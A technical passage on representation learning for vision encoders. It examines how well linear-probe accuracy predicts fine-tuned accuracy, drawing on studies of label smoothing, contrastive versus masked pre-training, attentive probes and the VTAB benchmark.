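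Given a photograph of a sports car, a network trained without label smoothing might give "convertible" a much higher probability than "toaster", since the car looks more like a convertible. Its loss pushes all the wrong scores down but doesn't push them to be equal. Label smoothing lowers the score for "convertible" and raises the score for "toaster" until they match.

At the optimum under label smoothing, every sports car gets the same 1,000 scores. The scores are $Wz + b$, so the features $z$ can differ between sports cars only in directions that $W$ maps to zero. Real networks move towards this optimum without reaching it, which harms a probe on Stanford Cars. The probe has to separate 196 makes, models and years, but ImageNet has only ten broad classes of car, so the probe needs the differences within each class.

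Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tested this idea on a ResNet-50. They trained it on ImageNet with nine losses or regularisers and measured how tightly each one packed the classes, using

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}.$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between the features of two images from the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all images. If every class shrank to a single point, $R^2$ would be 1. The table shows five of the nine, with accuracies in percent. Cosine softmax computes the scores from the angle between the features and each class's weights, and squared error replaces the cross-entropy with squared differences from the targets.

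| Training loss | ImageNet | $R^2$ | Cars, probe | Cars, fine-tuned | Pets, probe | Pets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 60.3 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 93.1 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 54.8 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 93.7 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.46 | 54.7 | 91.2 | 92.6 | 93.9 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 36.7 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 92.5 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 15.3 | 91.4 | 84.7 | 93.0 |

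On Cars, the probe accuracies differ by 45 points and the fine-tuned accuracies by 0.2. Of the nine losses, ordinary cross-entropy gives the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the best frozen features for most target tasks. Across all nine, the Spearman correlation between class separation and average probe accuracy on the target tasks was −0.93.

The losses differ in other ways too, so this correlation alone doesn't prove that packing the classes tightly causes the damage. A second experiment is more convincing because it changes only the temperature in cosine softmax, which controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar scores. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, but $R^2$ rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and probe accuracy on Cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%.

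Greater class separation helps when the new task uses the same classes as pre-training. When Kornblith and colleagues trained new linear classifiers to recognise ImageNet's classes from only 40,000 images, the networks with greater class separation did better. The same networks can therefore rank high on a source probe and last on a target probe. Pets is an intermediate case, since 25 of its 37 breeds correspond directly to ImageNet classes, and label smoothing raised probe accuracy on it by 0.9 points.

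This explanation covers label smoothing and dropout, but the experiments did not test the missing scale parameter or the auxiliary head. Not every way of reducing overfitting packs the classes more tightly. For example, stronger image augmentation raised ImageNet accuracy without changing class separation much.

### Why fine-tuning removes most of the difference

Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers represent the same images. The choice of loss made a consistent difference only in the last third of the network, where fine-tuning also changes layers substantially. The earlier layers still contain the detail that separates one car model from another, and fine-tuning can adjust the later layers to use it.

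Fine-tuning doesn't always close the gap. On SUN397, a dataset with 397 scene categories, the network trained with cosine softmax had a probe accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary cross-entropy, and it was still 6.5 points behind after fine-tuning. The squared-error network had a probe accuracy of only 39.9% but finished just 2.4 points behind. Probe accuracy correctly predicted that both networks would do worse than the one trained with ordinary cross-entropy, but it ranked the two in the wrong order.

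Label smoothing remained in use after these studies. Cherti and colleagues set it to 0.1 when fine-tuning CLIP encoders on ImageNet. An encoder fine-tuned this way may do badly on a linear probe for car models but still do well after further fine-tuning on that task. Comparing its probe accuracy with the original CLIP encoder's could therefore overstate the harm from the ImageNet training.

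## Comparing models trained by different methods

Probe accuracy predicts fine-tuned performance much less reliably across models pre-trained by different methods. On ImageNet, a large vision transformer pre-trained with MoCo v3, a contrastive method, scores 1.8 points higher on a linear probe than the same network pre-trained with MAE, but 1.8 points lower after fine-tuning. This is probably because the two methods shape the last layer differently, and a linear probe usually uses only that layer's output.

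### How contrastive pre-training separates classes

MoCo v3 makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it in different places and changing its colours. One network turns the first copy into a vector $q$. A second network, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first network's, turns the other copy into a vector $k$. For a batch of $B$ photographs, the loss for photograph $i$ is

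$$-\log \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\tau)},$$

where every vector has length one and $\tau$ is a small constant. The loss is low when $q_i$ points in nearly the same direction as $k_i$ and away from the vectors of the other photographs.

This is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that treats every photograph as its own class. The classifier's scores are linear in $q_i$, with the vectors $k_j$ in place of the rows of $W$ in a linear probe. Pre-training therefore already trains the model to produce vectors that a linear classifier can separate.

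Nothing in the loss refers to breeds or car models, so classes can only form indirectly. A close crop of one beagle's ear may look much like a crop of another's. An encoder that ignores cropping and colour will therefore tend to put photographs of beagles near one another. If each class forms a tight cluster, a linear rule can separate them. The squared distance from a vector $z$ to the mean $\mu_c$ of class $c$ is

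$$\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 - 2\mu_c\cdot z + \lVert \mu_c\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so the class with the nearest mean is the one with the highest linear score $\mu_c\cdot z - \tfrac12\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$.

This is only a tendency, because the loss acts on the output of a projection head and so affects the encoder's own features indirectly. The tendency also depends on alterations that remove easy clues such as colour. He et al. cite an earlier finding that using cropping as the only alteration lowered accuracy by 13 points for BYOL and 28 for SimCLR. BYOL and DINO also train for agreement between altered copies of a photograph, though without comparing it with the rest of the batch, and linear probes do well on their features too.

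### How masked pre-training works

MAE divides a photograph into 196 patches and removes 147 of them at random. The encoder processes the remaining 49. A smaller transformer, the decoder, then receives the encoder's 49 output vectors, along with a placeholder for each missing patch that marks its position. For each missing patch it predicts 768 numbers, the red, green and blue values of 16 × 16 pixels. The loss is the mean squared error over the set $M$ of missing patches:

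$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\frac{1}{768}\lVert \hat x_i - x_i\rVert^2.$$

After pre-training, people discard the decoder and give the encoder all 196 patches.

This loss doesn't reward linear separability. The decoder has eight nonlinear blocks, so the encoder can store information about an object in any form those blocks can decode. Predicting pixels also requires details of texture and lighting that a classifier would ignore. He et al. argue that the last layers of such a network specialise in reconstruction, and that a deeper decoder does some of the reconstruction instead, leaving the encoder's output more abstract. That would explain why, among their 19 settings, adding decoder blocks raised probe accuracy a lot but hardly changed fine-tuned accuracy. The share of hidden patches also affected probe accuracy more than fine-tuned accuracy. Probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to as low as 54.6%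 when the share was poorly chosen, while fine-tuning worked well with anything from 40% to 80% of the patches hidden.

Darcet, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling*, note that MAE needs a very large transformer to match the linear-probe accuracy of a DINO encoder 25 times smaller. They suggest that pixels are too low-level a target. An experiment by Lowe and colleagues supports this. They started with a small MAE encoder with improved masking. When they replaced its pixel targets with vectors from several layers of a slowly updated copy of the encoder, the accuracy of a probe on the patch average rose from 51.2% to 62.4%. Training on hidden patches can therefore produce more linearly separable features if the network predicts something more abstract than pixels.

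### The same network, ranked both ways

The clearest comparison of the two approaches uses ViT-L, a vision transformer with 24 blocks and about 300 million weights. He and colleagues report these results for three encoders. BEiT, another masked method, predicts codes that a separate network assigned to the hidden patches.

| Pre-training | ImageNet, linear probe | ImageNet, fine-tuned | Object detection, fine-tuned | Segmentation, fine-tuned |
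|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 77.6 | 84.1 | 49.3 | 49.1 |
| MAE | 75.8 | 85.9 | 53.3 | 53.6 |
| BEiT | 52.1 | 85.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

The detection scores are average precision on COCO, and the segmentation scores measure how well predicted regions overlap the true ones on ADE20K, a set of labelled scenes. MoCo v3 has the highest linear-probe accuracy and the lowest score in every other column. BEiT's probe accuracy is 25.5 points lower than MoCo v3's, but its fine-tuned accuracy is 1.1 points higher. Choosing a model by probe accuracy would mean picking MoCo v3, which scores 1.8 points below the best model on ImageNet after fine-tuning and 4 points below the best on detection.

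MAE's advantage doesn't seem to come from extra training. Its encoder made 1,600 passes over ImageNet and MoCo v3's made 300, but MAE's encoder processes only a quarter of each image per pass. On the same hardware, training took 31 hours for MAE and 36 for MoCo v3. Kaiming He and colleagues also report that MoCo v3 stops improving after about 300 passes with this network. For detection, they searched for good fine-tuning settings separately for each encoder, so MAE's advantage there is unlikely to come from settings that favoured it.

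### Training one block

To find out how much of an encoder has to change before MAE moves ahead, He and colleagues used partial fine-tuning, which trains only the last few blocks and the output layer. Training no blocks gives a linear probe, and training all 24 is ordinary fine-tuning. The MAE encoder in this experiment came from a shorter run of 800 passes and reached 73.5% with a linear probe and 84.9% after full fine-tuning.

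Training the last block alone raised its accuracy to 81.0%, closing about two thirds of the gap between the linear probe and full fine-tuning. Training only half of that block, a two-layer network that processes each patch vector separately, gave 79.1%. Training four or six blocks brought accuracy close to that of full fine-tuning.

MoCo v3 was 4.1 points ahead of MAE on the linear probe, but it fell behind when just one block was fine-tuned and was 2.6 points behind with four. MAE's features evidently held a lot of information about ImageNet's classes that one nonlinear layer could extract but a linear rule couldn't. Similarly, a single layer that computes the product $ab$ solves the task in the four-point example.

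Fine-tuning even one block of ViT-L adds about 12.6 million trainable weights to the linear probe's roughly one million. Partial fine-tuning also used the stronger augmentation and regularisation of full fine-tuning, and He and colleagues trained for up to 200 passes over the training data when that helped. They found that regularisation generally harms linear probes, so the difference in training recipe is unlikely to explain all of the 7.5-point jump, though it may explain some of it.

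### A small network with an even larger gap

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers*, made the same comparison with ViT-Tiny, which has only 5.7 million weights. They pre-trained it on ImageNet for 400 passes with each method, producing MoCov3-Tiny and MAE-Tiny. They also improved MAE-Tiny by distillation, training the attention pattern in its last layer to match that of a larger MAE encoder. The table shows each encoder's linear-probe accuracy, then its fine-tuned accuracy. iNat18 is a set of about 438,000 photographs of 8,142 species.

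| Dataset | MoCov3-Tiny, probe | Fine-tuned | MAE-Tiny, probe | Fine-tuned | Distilled MAE-Tiny, probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.1 | 76.8 | 23.3 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 78.4 |
| iNat18 | 36.2 | 54.5 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 10.7 | 63.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.4 | 83.9 | 31.0 | 78.9 | 58.4 | 85.0 |
| Cars | 44.5 | 83.9 | 8.8 | 78.8 | 16.4 | 87.5 |
| Aircraft | 44.8 | 73.7 | 12.8 | 64.6 | 20.1 | 79.2 |
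| Pets | 83.5 | 87.8 | 25.0 | 76.5 | 55.5 | 89.1 |
| Flowers | 93.2 | 94.8 | 48.9 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 95.2 |

On ImageNet, MAE-Tiny scores 38.8 points below MoCov3-Tiny on the linear probe but 1.2 points above it after fine-tuning. The order also reverses on iNat18, the other large dataset. On the five smaller datasets, MoCov3-Tiny beats MAE-Tiny both on the target-dataset probe and after fine-tuning.

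That success does not extend to the distilled encoder, which has lower probe accuracy than MoCov3-Tiny on all seven target datasets but higher accuracy on all seven after fine-tuning. A few of its fine-tuned leads are small, such as 0.4 points on Flowers, but on Aircraft it goes from 24.7 points behind to 5.5 points ahead. Some of the masked encoders' probe accuracies are also suspiciously low. An accuracy of 1.4% on iNat18 may mean that the classifier barely trained, as happened with SimSiam's unscaled features.

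Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing each model's layers with those of a network trained on ImageNet's labels. MoCov3-Tiny resembled that network at almost every depth, whereas MAE-Tiny resembled it only in the lower layers. They then kept only the first few pre-trained blocks, gave the rest random weights and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Most of the benefit of pre-training came from the lower blocks.

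This explains the reversal on ImageNet well. A linear probe scores the output of the last layer, which mattered least for the fine-tuned result on ImageNet. The upper layers did matter on the small datasets, which had too few examples for fine-tuning to relearn them, so MAE-Tiny's weak upper layers hurt its performance.

### Twenty-six encoders on eleven other datasets

Comparing pairs of encoders can show that reversals happen, but not how common they are. Marks and colleagues compared 26 encoders, each a ResNet-50 or a mid-sized vision transformer (ViT-B) pre-trained on ImageNet. They tested each encoder on ImageNet in five ways: linear probing, nearest neighbours, and fine-tuning on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labels. They then used linear probing, nearest neighbours and full fine-tuning on 11 other datasets. Some of these had new categories, such as bird species, and others showed ImageNet's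 categories in different visual styles.

The ImageNet linear probe was the best predictor tested on average, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.85 with other rankings of the models, and nearest neighbours had 0.84. Those averages include rankings based on frozen features, which favour the ImageNet probes. On datasets with new categories, for example, the linear probe had a correlation of 0.95 with nearest-neighbour accuracy, compared with 0.62 for full fine-tuning on ImageNet.

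The 10% test was the best predictor of fine-tuned accuracy on the other datasets. More surprisingly, full fine-tuning on ImageNet was a worse predictor than the source probes, even though the models were also fine-tuned on those other datasets. Its correlation with fine-tuned accuracy was 0.73 for new categories and 0.61 for new styles. With 26 encoders, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.87, so the exact values are uncertain, but the source probes were better predictors for every type of dataset that Marks and colleagues examined.

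They offer two explanations. First, most of the other datasets are much smaller than ImageNet, so fine-tuning on them takes about as many steps as fine-tuning on a fraction of ImageNet. Second, their probes used batch normalisation, but their fine-tuning did not. Together these suggest that the 10% test may succeed because of a shared weakness in the fine-tuning. Short runs leave little time to correct badly scaled features, so the same encoders may fail both on a tenth of ImageNet and on the small datasets. Better-scaled fine-tuning might make the two sets of results agree less.

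The encoders also differ less in accuracy after full fine-tuning on ImageNet. Several encoders with almost identical fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet had very different fine-tuned accuracy on Caltech-256, CUB and the object-recognition set Pascal VOC. Fine-tuned ImageNet accuracy can therefore be a poor basis for choosing an encoder for another task, even when its developers advertise that score.

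### Does the architecture explain the gap?

Kaiming He and colleagues attribute MAE's low linear-probe accuracy but high fine-tuned accuracy to strong but nonlinear features. Marks and colleagues attribute it mostly to the encoder's architecture instead. They plotted fine-tuned against linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet and fitted a regression line to the 26 points. Masked encoders gained more from fine-tuning than contrastive ones, but every vision transformer lay above the line, whatever its pre-training, and masked methods usually use transformers. For two methods, DINO and MoCo v3, they had both a ResNet-50 and a transformer, and in each case the ResNet lay below the line and the transformer above it.

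This is good evidence that architecture affects the gain, but much weaker evidence that the training method doesn't. The two methods the study could test on two architectures both train a model to produce similar outputs for altered views of the same image. The study had no ResNet trained with MAE, so it couldn't show whether a masked method loses its unusual pattern when the architecture changes.

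The ViT-L models share an architecture and differ only in pre-training method. Fine-tuning adds 6.5 points to MoCo v3's probe accuracy, 10.1 to MAE's and 33.1 to BEiT's. With ViT-Tiny, it adds 14.7 points to MoCo v3's and 54.7 to MAE's. Because encoders with the same backbone gain such different amounts, the backbone is unlikely to explain most of the gap between probe and fine-tuned accuracy.

Marks and colleagues had no ViT-L or ViT-Tiny encoders, so their claim might still hold for ViT-B. Scores collected in *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) make it possible to check. All five encoders below are ViT-B models with 16-pixel patches, pre-trained on ImageNet:

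| Encoder | What it learned to match or predict | Linear probe | Fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT v2 | Codes based on another encoder's features | 79.0 | 85.0 | 6.0 |
| iBOT | Altered views, and features of hidden patches | 78.7 | 84.0 | 5.3 |
| DINO | Altered views | 77.3 | 82.8 | 5.5 |
| MAE | Pixels | 67.7 | 83.6 | 15.9 |
| SimMIM | Pixels | 51.5 | 83.8 | 32.3 |

Fine-tuning improves on linear-probe accuracy by 5.3 to 32.3 points within one architecture. The fine-tuned scores come from the encoders' original papers, which use different recipes, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 27-point spread. BYOL's ResNet-50 gains 3.4 points, only about two fewer than DINO's transformer.

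The table also shows that "contrastive" and "masked" are too broad as categories. BEiT v2 predicts hidden patches, yet it gains about as much as DINO. The two encoders with large gains both learned to predict pixels. The original BEiT also fits this pattern, since the codes it predicts came from a network trained to reconstruct images. Someone comparing encoders should therefore check what each one learned to predict, and trust the probe least when only some of them learned to predict pixels or something close to them.

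### How an attentive probe works

Part of the masked encoders' disadvantage comes from the linear probe's input. Averaging the patch vectors weights every patch equally, and pre-training may never have optimized the summary token to hold useful information. An attentive probe keeps the encoder frozen but learns from the labels how to combine the patch vectors.

In the simplest version, the probe has one extra learned vector $u$, called a query. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the patch vectors of a photograph. The probe first computes a score $u\cdot x_i$ for each patch. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

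$$a_i = \frac{\exp(u\cdot x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u\cdot x_j)}.$$

It then adds up the weighted patch vectors and applies a linear classifier to the result:

$$v=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i x_i,\qquad \hat p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wv+b).$$

Training adjusts $u$, $W$ and $b$ together. If $u$ is zero, every patch gets the same weight and the result is an ordinary linear probe on the patch average.

In the earlier example, the bird covers 10 of 196 patches and gets only about 5% of the weight in a plain average. If the query scores each bird patch 4 higher than the background patches, each bird patch gets $e^4\approx 55$ times as much weight as a background patch, and the bird patches together get about 75% of the total. The classifier then receives a vector that mostly describes the bird.

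Most attentive probes use several queries, which can pick out different parts of an object, such as a beak and a tail. The probe multiplies each patch vector by a matrix and divides the result into slices, one per query. Each query pools its slice across the patches, and the probe joins the pooled slices into one vector for the classifier. Some versions also add a small nonlinear network after the pooling, which makes the probe about as powerful as one transformer block.

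*Attention, Please!* measured how much such a probe helps different encoders on ImageNet. With 32 queries, it raised accuracy by 13.6 points for SimMIM and 7.9 for MAE, but by only 0.5 for DINO and iBOT. The largest gain was 24.3 points, for DiT, an image generator not trained to summarise images. MAE's gain shrank as the network grew, from 17.2 points for a small transformer to 3.3 for ViT-L. To test whether finding the object matters, the paper replaced the weights of one query at a time with equal weights. Accuracy fell more for queries that had concentrated on the labelled object than for queries that had spread their weight widely.

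### How attentive probes change the order

Replacing the linear probe with an attentive one moves masked encoders up the ranking, sometimes past contrastive ones. In the same 2025 paper, MAE's ViT-B goes from 6.6 points behind BYOL's ResNet-50 to 0.5 ahead, and CAPI, Darcet and colleagues' masked encoder, goes from 0.8 points behind CLIP to 0.2 ahead. But the order of the five ViT-B encoders in the table above stays the same, with BEiT v2 first and SimMIM last. Both probes rank three of the ten pairs differently from fine-tuning. One of these pairs, MAE and SimMIM, differs by only 0.2 points after fine-tuning.

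Lowe and colleagues (2026) found larger changes with a stronger attentive probe that includes the extra nonlinear network. The table shows results for five of their encoders on ImageNet and iNat21, a later and larger set of species photographs. Data2vec 2.0 is a masked method that predicts features produced by a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

| Encoder | ImageNet, linear | ImageNet, attentive | iNat21, linear | iNat21, attentive |
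|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 76.2 | 77.3 | 57.3 | 68.4 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 67.2 | 76.0 | 43.3 | 70.7 |
| iBOT, ViT-L | 80.3 | 79.2 | 66.5 | 74.3 |
| MAE, ViT-L | 75.5 | 79.5 | 51.8 | 76.3 |
| data2vec 2.0, ViT-L | 72.7 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 72.7 |

With ViT-B on ImageNet, MoCo v3 leads MAE by 9.0 points under a linear probe but by only 1.3 under an attentive probe. Kaiming He and colleagues report fine-tuned accuracies of 83.2% for MoCo v3 and 83.6% for MAE, so the attentive probe comes much closer to the fine-tuned result but still ranks the two models in the wrong order. On iNat21, MAE trails by 14 points under the linear probe but leads by 2.3 under the attentive probe.

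With ViT-L, data2vec 2.0 moves from behind MAE to slightly ahead of it on ImageNet. Fine-tuning results partly support the higher ranking. Data2vec 2.0 was the best of the large masked encoders when Lowe and colleagues fine-tuned them with LoRA on ImageNet or fully on ADE20K. However, their own encoder did best with full fine-tuning on ImageNet, and it also had the highest score of that group on both probes.

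Different attentive probes can rank models differently. Lowe and colleagues found MAE's ViT-L 0.3 points ahead of iBOT's on ImageNet. Darcet and colleagues used a simpler head, with one query and no extra nonlinear network, and found iBOT 1.5 points ahead (80.9% against 79.4%). They also found iBOT ahead on iNaturalist, where Lowe and colleagues found it behind. Attentive scores are comparable only if they come from the same kind of head and the same training recipe, and this matters even more for them than for linear scores.

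### Whether a stronger head still measures the encoder

A stronger head makes it harder to tell what the encoder contributed. In the extreme case, the head would be a full transformer trained on raw pixels with ImageNet's labels. The encoder would then do nothing, and the score would measure only what the head had learned. An attentive probe is far from that extreme, but if it has a nonlinear network after the pooling, training it is more like training a transformer block than fitting a linear classifier.

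The number of weights in the head is a poor guide to how much it contributes to accuracy. For MAE's ViT-B, an attentive probe with just over 200,000 weights reached 70.3% on ImageNet, while the linear probe, with almost four times as many, reached 67.7%. Adding a single query of 768 numbers to a linear classifier gave 71.7%. These heads are too small to have learned much about recognising objects by themselves, so most of the improvement must come from using information already in the patch vectors.

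CAPI provides even stronger evidence. During its pre-training, a separate network called the predictor learns to collect information from the visible patches. Darcet and colleagues used the predictor's first attention layer to pool the patch vectors, then fitted an ordinary linear classifier. Compared with plain averaging, this raised accuracy from 77.1% to 81.1% on ImageNet and from 49.1% to 69.6% on iNat21. Because the predictor learned how to combine the patches without labels, the gain reflects pre-training and not a more flexible classifier.

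A linear probe is also biased, because it favors encoders that have gathered their information into one vector. Measuring this is fair for someone who will store one vector per image, but fine-tuning can change how the patches are combined.

Small training differences also affect the comparison. In the 2025 paper, inserting an extra matrix between the patch average and the classifier raised MAE's accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%. Two linear steps in a row can't represent anything that one can't, so the gain must come from the training process. Some of the apparent benefit of a better head may also come from easier optimisation.

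With few labels, a more powerful probe can make an encoder look worse. Lowe and colleagues tested seven tasks based on natural photographs, with 1,000 training images each. For iBOT's ViT-L, a linear probe on the summary token averaged 68.8%, and an attentive probe averaged only 56.4%. For MAE's ViT-L, the averages were 60.1% and 65.7%, so switching to the attentive probe reversed the ranking of the two encoders. The attentive probe had to learn a replacement for iBOT's already good summary token from 1,000 images.

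An attentive-probe score therefore depends on the encoder, the head and the labelled set. This is not a drawback if the finished system will use the same frozen encoder and head. There is still little evidence that attentive probes predict the ranking of encoders by fine-tuned accuracy better than linear probes do, and the five ViT-B encoders provide none. It is more informative to run both probes on every encoder and compare the scores. A large difference, such as SimMIM's 13.6 points, suggests that the linear probe has missed much of what the encoder learned.

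## The effect of the target task and the number of labels

Most of the target tasks so far have involved identifying what a photograph shows. Probe accuracy often predicts fine-tuned accuracy less well when the task is to judge where an object is or which way it faces. More labels can also weaken the prediction, because encoders with very different probe accuracies may then reach almost the same accuracy after fine-tuning.

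### Nineteen tasks in three groups

*A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) introduced VTAB, a set of 19 tasks. Seven "natural" tasks use ordinary photographs, such as Pets, Flowers and the house numbers in SVHN. Four "specialised" tasks use satellite or medical images. Eight "structured" tasks involve predicting the layout of a scene, such as how many objects it contains or how far away the nearest one is, and most of their images are computer-generated. Every task is a classification problem, so a model predicts distance by choosing one of a few ranges.

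The study compared 17 encoders pre-trained on ImageNet, nearly all with the ResNet-50 architecture. Some were trained with all or a tenth of the ImageNet labels, some on self-supervised tasks such as jigsaw puzzles, and some on both. Seven came from image generators or autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. Zhai and colleagues probed and fine-tuned each encoder on every task, first with 1,000 labelled images and then with the full training set. They tried the same two learning rates and two training lengths for both methods. This keeps the comparison even, but the probes had no L2 penalty, and some may have had the same scaling problem as SimSiam.

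Zhai and colleagues report low Kendall correlations between the two tests on many tasks, particularly specialised and structured ones. The table uses their published accuracies with 1,000 labels to check this for each of the four specialised tasks and a selection of the others. The last column gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, by choosing the model the probe ranks first.

| Task | Group | Kendall's $\tau_b$ | Loss |
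|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Natural | 0.86 | 0.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Natural | 0.42 | 12.8 |
| Satellite scenes (Resisc45) | Specialised | 0.83 | 0.0 |
| Land use (EuroSAT) | Specialised | 0.79 | 0.3 |
| Tumour tissue (Camelyon) | Specialised | 0.72 | 2.4 |
| Eye disease (Retinopathy) | Specialised | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| Number of objects (Clevr) | Structured | 0.53 | 5.6 |
| Position of a shape (dSprites) | Structured | 0.28 | 2.8 |
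| Horizontal angle of a toy (SmallNORB) | Structured | 0.14 | 12.1 |
| Distance to nearest object (Clevr) | Structured | 0.07 | 6.4 |

Linear-probe accuracy predicts fine-tuned performance on the specialised tasks better than Zhai and colleagues suggest in their summary. The correlation is above 0.7 for three of the four tasks, although satellite images and tissue samples look very different from most ImageNet images.

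The exception, Retinopathy, is probably a poor test of either method with such a small search over settings, so its negative correlation is weak evidence about the encoders. Nine of the published results on it are exactly 73.6%, which is presumably what a classifier gets by giving every image the most common label. In these runs no encoder beat that score after fine-tuning on 1,000 images, although a much larger search raised three of them to 78.4–79.0%.

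The probe predicts fine-tuned performance less well on the structured tasks. On dSprites, where the task is to predict the horizontal position of a simple shape, the four autoencoders reach probe accuracies of 59.7% to 66.5%, while the three encoders trained on all the ImageNet labels reach only 40.2% to 42.7%. After fine-tuning, the autoencoders score between 68.8% and 91.4%, and the three encoders score between 81.0% and 92.5%. One of those three is the most accurate of all 17 models after fine-tuning, although it ranked 12th on the probe.

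The encoders' training tasks probably explain this. An autoencoder has to record where a shape is to draw it again. A network that learns to name objects gains nothing from recording position in its last layer, because an object's name doesn't depend on where it appears. Its earlier layers still respond to particular places in the image, so fine-tuning can recover the position. Similarly, training on ImageNet's broad classes removed detail about car models from the last layers, but fine-tuning could restore it.

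A task's group doesn't fully determine how well probe accuracy predicts fine-tuned accuracy, as the results on SVHN show. BigBiGAN, an image generator trained together with an encoder, has the highest probe accuracy on SVHN at 69.8%, more than 15 points ahead of the next model. After fine-tuning it reaches 76.8%, while an encoder pre-trained to recognise how far an image had been rotated reaches 89.6%. SVHN consists of photographs, but reading digits is quite different from recognising ImageNet's objects.

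### Two reversals, one of them doubtful

The clearest reversal in VTAB's averages over all 19 tasks involves a conditional GAN. A GAN trains one network to generate images and another, the discriminator, to tell them from real ones. In a conditional GAN, both also receive class labels. Zhai and colleagues used the discriminator as an encoder and compared it with two encoders trained on image patches, one to solve jigsaw puzzles and the other to predict the relative position of two patches.

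| Encoder | Mean probe accuracy | Mean fine-tuned accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN | 42.5 | 35.3 |
| Relative patch location | 41.8 | 50.8 |
| Jigsaw | 40.0 | 51.1 |

The GAN goes from slightly ahead of the patch-based encoders with the probe to about 15 points behind them after fine-tuning, but some of its fine-tuning runs clearly failed. On DTD, which has 47 classes, its accuracy fell from 34.5% with the probe to 2.1% after fine-tuning, which is chance level. The fine-tuned network also did no better than chance at counting objects in Clevr or locating shapes in dSprites. Taking the higher of the GAN's two scores on every task raises its average to 44.7%, still about six points below the patch-based encoders. The ranking therefore still reverses, but failed training accounts for more than half of the deficit.

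BigBiGAN is a cleaner example because none of its results look like a failed run. Its average probe accuracy is 54.9%, ahead of two semi-supervised encoders at 52.6% and 52.0%, which were trained on a tenth of the ImageNet labels plus an additional task that used all the images without labels. After fine-tuning, BigBiGAN reaches 59.1%, while the semi-supervised encoders reach 64.8% and 63.9%. The generative models used smaller images than the others, which may have contributed to this reversal.

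The semi-supervised encoders also show that a probe can rank encoders in the same order as fine-tuning but exaggerate the differences between them. They trail the encoder trained on all the labels by 4.5 and 5.1 points on the probe, but by only 0.8 and 1.7 after fine-tuning. Someone deciding whether to pay for the other 90% of the labels would reach different conclusions from the two tests.

Linear evaluation seems to predict average accuracy better than Zhai and colleagues suggest when they call it a poor proxy for how well an encoder learns new tasks from few labels. The probe misorders 14 of the 136 pairs of encoders, and 11 of those 14 involve a generative model. Among the ten non-generative encoders, it misorders only three of 45 pairs. Zhai and colleagues' conclusion holds better for a single structured task, where the errors don't average out.

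### Measuring the labels that pre-training saves

Accuracy is not the only way to express what an encoder is worth. In *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, Newell and Deng (2020) measure how many labels pre-training saves. Suppose a pre-trained network reaches some accuracy after fine-tuning on $n$ labelled images, and the same network needs $\hat n$ images to reach that accuracy from random weights. The utility of pre-training is

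$$U(n) = \frac{\hat n}{n} - 1.$$

If fine-tuning on 100 images does as well as training from random weights on 500, then $U(100) = 500/100 - 1 = 4$, so pre-training saves four labels for every one used. A utility of zero means it saves none. Utility is undefined when the fine-tuned network does better than the randomly initialised one does at any point in the experiment.

Newell and Deng needed a very large supply of labelled images to measure $\hat n$ for many values of $n$, so they rendered their own from 3D models of ten kinds of object, such as chairs and aeroplanes. They could make the task harder by varying the textures, colours, viewpoints and lighting. They pre-trained the encoders on the same images without labels, so the encoders didn't have to adapt to a new kind of picture.

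They compared four pre-training methods. One was a variational autoencoder (VAE) and another was rotation prediction. The other two, CMC and AMDIM, were contrastive. CMC matches the brightness of an image with its colours, and AMDIM matches altered copies of an image, including features from the middle of the network. On the hardest dataset, where all four properties varied, a small ResNet had these probe accuracies for naming the object:

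| Pre-training | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| AMDIM | 74.5 |
| CMC | 69.0 |
| Rotation prediction | 32.9 |
| VAE | 31.5 |

AMDIM's linear-probe accuracy is more than 40 points higher than rotation prediction's, but after fine-tuning for object classification, AMDIM consistently saved fewer labels than either rotation prediction or CMC. Similarly, the network that AMDIM's developers recommend had much higher probe accuracy than a ResNet-50 of similar size but was less accurate after fine-tuning.

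Newell and Deng conclude that linear evaluation does not correlate with fine-tuned performance, but they compared only four methods, which is too few to establish this. Two rankings of four methods would match perfectly by chance one time in 24, so an imperfect match is weak evidence either way. The probe also used all the labelled training images, about 400,000 on the hardest dataset, while pre-training saved the most labels when fine-tuning had only a few hundred. Part of the disagreement may come from this difference in the number of labels. The study does establish that a very large lead on the probe can disappear after fine-tuning.

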